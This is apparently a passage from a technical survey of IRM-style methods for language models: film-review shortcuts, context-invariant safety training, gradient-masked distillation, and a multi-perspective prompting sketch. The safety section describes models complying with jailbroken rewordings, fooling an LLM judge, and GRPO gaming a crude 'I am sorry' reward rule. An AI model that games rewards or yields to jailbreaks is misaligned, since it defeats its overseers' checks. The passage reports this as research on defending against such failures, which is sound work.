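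The last test used film reviews. In 5% of them, the name Morgan Freeman indicated a positive review and the name Adam Sandler a negative one. This signal was always right in one training environment and 85% of the time in the other. The table shows accuracy over all test reviews, then how many points accuracy fell when the name was misleading.

| Training | Overall accuracy (%) | Loss on negative reviews | Loss on positive reviews | Average loss |
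|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.9 | 22.1 | 15.1 | 18.6 |
| IRM, λ = 10 | 74.5 | 17.9 | 11.4 | 14.6 |
| IRM, λ = 50 | 73.2 | 13.4 | 3.1 | 8.2 |
| IRM, λ = 75 | 72.6 | 12.4 | −0.1 | 6.1 |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 70.4 | 14.8 | −5.1 | 4.9 |

The average loss keeps falling up to λ = 100, but the last drop is misleading because it combines two effects that partly cancel. Negative reviews became more sensitive to the name again, while positive reviews did better with the "negative" actor than with no inserted name. No single λ suits all these tasks. Grunenwald and colleagues favoured values from 10, for the highest accuracy on film reviews, to 1,000, for the biographies.

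Because the language network's weights stayed fixed, these results provide little evidence about networks whose weights are all trained and which can memorise the exceptions to a shortcut.

### Safe behaviour under rewording

Two methods from 2026 for training language models borrow the idea of IRM but replace its penalty. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a common weakness of safety training, where a model may refuse a harmful request but comply when someone rewords it. Its environments are different wordings of the same intent. Some wordings are *anchors*, such as multiple-choice questions, whose answers a simple program can check. The others are open-ended and include common jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Another language model has to judge the answers to the open-ended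 wordings, and it can be fooled.

What the method holds constant is the model's average reward across wordings, or equivalently its risk, the negative of that reward. V-REx also equalises risks, but here it has a dangerous side effect. With one anchor and one open-ended wording, V-REx minimises

(R_anchor + R_open)/2 + λ(R_anchor − R_open)²/4.

The derivative with respect to R_anchor is 1/2 − λ(R_open − R_anchor)/2. If the open-ended risk is 0.5 higher, this derivative is negative for any λ above 2, so the objective improves when the model gets worse at the questions with reliable answers. Wang and colleagues instead use the penalty

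(R_open − R_anchor)²,

and treat R_anchor as a constant when they compute the gradient. The penalty can then change only the open-ended behaviour. If the open-ended reward is higher than the anchor reward, the penalty pushes it down, on the assumption that the model has fooled the judge. A model that was truly better at open-ended answers would also be penalised.

They added this penalty to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt, and trained Qwen-2.5-14B on safety, moral reasoning and arithmetic. The table shows the percentage of intents for which the model answered *every* wording correctly. The test prompts were built by a different procedure from the training prompts.

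| Domain | GRPO | GRPO with V-REx | GRPO with anchored penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 13.7 | 8.8 | 60.8 |
| Moral reasoning | 14.7 | 3.7 | 47.8 |
| Arithmetic | 40.7 | 42.5 | 61.1 |

The average gain over plain GRPO was 33.5 percentage points. Extra data cannot explain it, because all three versions trained on the same groups of prompts. With GSPO, a related training method, the average gain was 24.6 points, but the arithmetic score fell from 54.9% to 51.3%. Wang and colleagues did not compare their penalty with IRMv1.

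In a further test, they replaced the judge with a crude rule that rewarded phrases such as "I am sorry". Plain GRPO learned to satisfy the rule, but a stricter judge rated its behaviour as poor. The model with the anchored penalty also satisfied the rule, but the stricter judge rated its behaviour as good, because the anchors still supplied a reliable signal. This is good evidence that a few checkable questions can limit the damage from a bad reward, at least when they test the same intent.

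### Gradients that agree across subjects

Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, apply the idea to distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's worked solutions. They used GPT-4.5 to reduce each problem to its logical structure and then rewrite it once each for mathematics, medicine, law and science, which serve as the four environments.

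Here the quantity that should be the same is the gradient, the direction in which each problem would change the model's parameters. For each parameter, the method computes the mean gradient ḡ over the four subjects and the variance V, and then updates the parameter using

ḡ · exp(−τV), with τ = 0.5.

If the four gradients are all 1, the variance is zero and the update uses the full mean of 1. If they are 3, −1, 3 and −1, the mean is still 1 but the variance is 4, so the factor exp(−2) shrinks the update to 0.14. A further step converts the result for use with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights.

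This mask replaces the IRMv1 penalty but does not constrain the final model. The factor is never exactly zero, so the update is zero only where the mean gradient is zero, as in ordinary training on the same problems. The mask can change which of these zero-gradient solutions training reaches by slowing changes to parameters for which the subjects' gradients disagree.

The small model was LLaMA-2-7B. The table shows percentage accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks under a change of subject or style. IRM and V-REx are among the eight baselines, the strongest of which was Pareto-GS, a method that balances conflicting gradients.

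| Method | ARB | LogiQA 2.0 | ReClor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.1 | 61.2 | 70.3 |
| IRM | 69.1 | 64.3 | 72.7 |
| V-REx | 69.8 | 64.9 | 73.1 |
| Pareto-GS | 73.2 | 69.3 | 76.5 |
| Rewritten problems, no mask | 75.1 | 70.4 | 78.4 |
| Rewritten problems with mask | 79.4 | 74.8 | 82.1 |

IRM improves on ordinary fine-tuning by two to four points. The full method gains far more, but most of that gain comes from the rewritten problems. On ARB, they account for 10.0 of the 14.3 points, and the mask for 4.3. Cheng and colleagues attribute part of their lead over Pareto-GS to the rewritten problems, which suggests that the baselines were not trained on them. If so, the table does not reliably show whether the mask is better than the IRM penalty.

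Rewriting problems can also inflate test accuracy if versions of the same problem appear in both the training and test data. When Cheng and colleagues allowed this, accuracy on ARB rose to 89.2%, slightly above GPT-4.5's 88.7%, because the model had partly learned the problems' logical structure in training.

### Asking one question in many contexts

Lopez-Paz proposes to look for invariance after training, when a language model answers a question. The environments are the contexts in which someone asks it, such as different professions, framings or languages. The procedure works as follows:

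1. Ask the model which perspectives might change the answer.
2. Have it answer the question from each perspective.
3. Give it all the answers and ask what is invariant across them.
4. Optionally, fine-tune the model on the answer that survives.

For a set of symptoms, the perspectives might be those of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. *Self-consistency*, an existing technique, samples several answers to the same prompt and takes a majority vote. Lopez-Paz instead varies the prompt and keeps only what the answers have in common, even if that common part was unlikely under each prompt. If the answers have nothing in common, the model should decline to answer.

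The proposal borrows the principle of IRM but has no risk term, penalty or labels. It checks only whether the model's answers agree with one another. It also has a counterpart to the useless constant representation. Lopez-Paz warns that with too many contexts, the common part may become empty of content, and without labels, no accuracy requirement rules out such answers.

Lopez-Paz argues that language models may suit the principle better than classifiers do. A classifier that outputs "waterbird" does not show whether it used the bird or the water behind it. A language model may write out its reasoning and mention the water, so one can compare reasons as well as answers. The comparison only works if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. He offers the procedure as a sketch and reports no experiments.

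Lopez-Paz's main caveat is that the contexts of one model are not independent sources. Comparing them can show that an answer depends on how the question was framed, but not that the whole training corpus was wrong. In his example, a corpus repeatedly states that the capital of France is Berlin. A model trained on it might well give that answer whether it responds as a historian, a geographer or a travel agent, and the optional fine-tuning would then reinforce the error. To catch such mistakes, he recommends drawing environments from different models, retrieved documents or real-world experiments.
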